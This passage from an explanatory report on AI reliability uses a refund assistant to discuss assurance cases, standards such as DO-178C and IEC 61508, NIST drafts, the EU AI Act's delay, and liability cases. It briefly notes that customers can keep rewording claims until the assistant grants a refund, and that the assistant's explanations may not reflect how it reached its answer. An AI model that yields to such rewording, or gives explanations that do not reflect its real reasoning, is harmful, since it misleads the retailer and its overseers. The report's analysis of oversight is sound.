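The retailer now has test scores, a proof about its payment code, a measured catch rate for its reviewers and monthly audits. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim, such as "this system is fit to pay refunds under $50 without approval", and states the assumptions behind it. Pan, Hong and Xie call their version a reliability case and complete one for the Californian test cars, using headings that also suit the refund assistant.

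| Heading | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide refund requests under the current policy and pass unclear ones to staff |
| Operating conditions | Website orders, refunds up to $50, one pinned model version |
| What counts as a failure | A wrong decision or amount, a false statement about the policy, or a disclosure of personal data |
| Measures | Failures per 1,000 requests, by type and severity |
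| Test evidence | 475 of 500 website cases passed, and a proof that refunds never exceed the order total |
| Monitoring | 500 random audits a month, plus automatic checks on every message |
| Limits and renewal | No evidence about marketplace orders, and new tests after any change to the model, instructions or tools |

Filling in the table makes gaps easier to see. Here the test evidence covers only website orders, so the system should send marketplace customers to staff until somebody has tested it on marketplace orders. The last row also sets an expiry date for the case. Pan, Hong and Xie advise teams to write the case before giving a system more independence.

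An assurance case can be no more certain than its weakest assumption, and small doubts about several assumptions add up. Suppose the claim depends on four assumptions: the test cases resemble real requests, the grading is right, the reviewers catch most mistakes, and the payment code has no bug. If each is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the probability that all four are true is only 81%. If they aren't independent, the probability is still at least 80%, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed four times 5%, or 20%.

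The people who write the case usually want the system to go live, so they can easily overlook a weak step in the argument. Someone outside the team should therefore look for flaws in it and have the authority to delay the release. Pan, Hong and Xie also acknowledge that there is little field data. They regard controls on agents' actions and memory as sound engineering practice, but nobody has yet measured how much these controls improve reliability in use.

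### What standards and the law require

In industries with a long history of dangerous failures, companies don't set their own reliability targets. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before they enter service, and that the target depends on what a failure would cause. The aircraft software standard DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, rather than setting a failure rate. It demands more evidence where a failure could cause the aircraft to crash. Developers can't trace the refund policy into a language model this way, because no line of code in the model implements it.

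IEC 61508, a standard for industrial control systems, limits how often safety functions may fail, such as a device that shuts down an overheating boiler. For functions in frequent or continuous use, even the lowest of its four levels requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The refund assistant makes about seven mistakes an hour. Nobody expects it to meet this standard, but an engineer following the same approach would rely on the cap in the payment code for protection and assume that the assistant will sometimes fail.

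Official guidance on testing AI is much less demanding. The draft NIST AI 800-2, released in January 2026, contains voluntary practices for one kind of test, automated benchmarks, which NIST notes can't meet every objective. Princeton University asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal from accuracy and to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an option. Princeton also asked for reports to distinguish systems that assist people from systems that act alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for the first kind but not the second.

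NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft known as NIST AI 200-2, appeared in August and was open for comments until 6 October. It covers a wider range of evidence and describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. The retailer could use the framework to decide what to measure, but would still have to decide what result is good enough.

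The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, software for sorting job applications, and credit scoring as examples. An ordinary refund assistant is probably not high-risk, but a similar system could be if the retailer used it to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay by instalments.

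The EU has postponed these duties. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

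A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers how a provider manages quality across its organisation.

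None of these documents certifies that a system works. The NIST drafts help organisations measure performance but set no pass mark. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but gives no figure, and for most of the listed uses the provider assesses its own compliance. The Act also requires human oversight, including that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, but the experiments above suggest that awareness alone will not prevent over-reliance.

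### Who pays when it fails?

Somebody has to bear the loss when an uncertified system goes wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but they are likely to find its reasoning persuasive, because a customer has no way to know which parts of a company's website to distrust.

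Suppliers of professional work can lose money too. Pan, Hong and Xie mention that a report by Deloitte Australia for the Australian government cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee.

Software contracts often limit how much the retailer could recover from the model's supplier, for example to the past year's fees. At $5,000 a month, that would be at most $60,000, the same as one month of the ordinary wrong payments in the earlier example. Insurance can cover more, but the retailer needs to check whether its policy covers false statements by software as well as by employees. An insurer with few past claims to go on will also want to know the largest possible loss, and the spending cap provides that figure for payments. Neither a contract nor insurance helps a customer who never complains about the assistant's wrong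 refusal.

### Human staff come without a guarantee too

Nobody can prove that an employee will decide every refund correctly either. Employees misread policies, get tired and occasionally steal. Companies manage these risks with training, spending limits, second signatures and audits, and the assistant needs much the same safeguards. Machines can also do better than people. Waymo's cars, for example, have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If the assistant makes fewer and less serious mistakes than the staff, refusing to use it until somebody proves it correct would leave customers worse off.

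This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it depends on a comparison that many companies can't make because they have never measured their staff's error rate. Even if the staff and the assistant have the same error rate, their mistakes can do different amounts of damage, mainly because every copy of the assistant tends to make the same ones. Suppose that a new rule affects 10,000 claims a month, and that any reader has a 10% chance of misunderstanding it. If 50 employees share the claims equally and read the rule independently, about five will misunderstand it, affecting about 1,000 claims. The chance that more than ten misunderstand it, affecting over 2,000 claims, is less than 1%. The assistant has a 90% chance of getting every claim right and a 10% chance of getting all 10,000 wrong. The average is 1,000 wrong claims in both cases, but a retailer that uses the assistant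 has to be ready for a month with 10,000.

Employees' mistakes aren't fully independent, since a manager who misunderstands the rule may teach it wrongly to all 50. Shared behaviour makes a second copy of the same model a poor check on the first, but it also makes mistakes easier to correct. Once the team corrects the assistant's instructions and tests the change, every copy follows them, whereas 50 employees each have to read the memo.

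A shared mistake affects more customers when the assistant works quickly. It handles about 137 requests an hour, day and night, so a fault that begins at six on Friday evening and goes unnoticed until nine on Monday morning could affect more than 8,600 customers. An employee who takes five minutes per request handles only 12 an hour during a shift, and a nearby colleague may overhear the mistake. Customers can also keep rewording a claim until the assistant grants a refund, whereas an employee would become suspicious.

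Accountability also differs. An employee can explain a decision, learn from a complaint and lose a job over a serious lapse, all of which encourage care. The assistant can also produce an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The retailer therefore has to make a person responsible for the system, with the authority to switch it off and enough time to read the audits. The member of staff who approves large refunds can't fill this role by default, because checking 5,000 approvals a month at three minutes each already takes 250 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a month.
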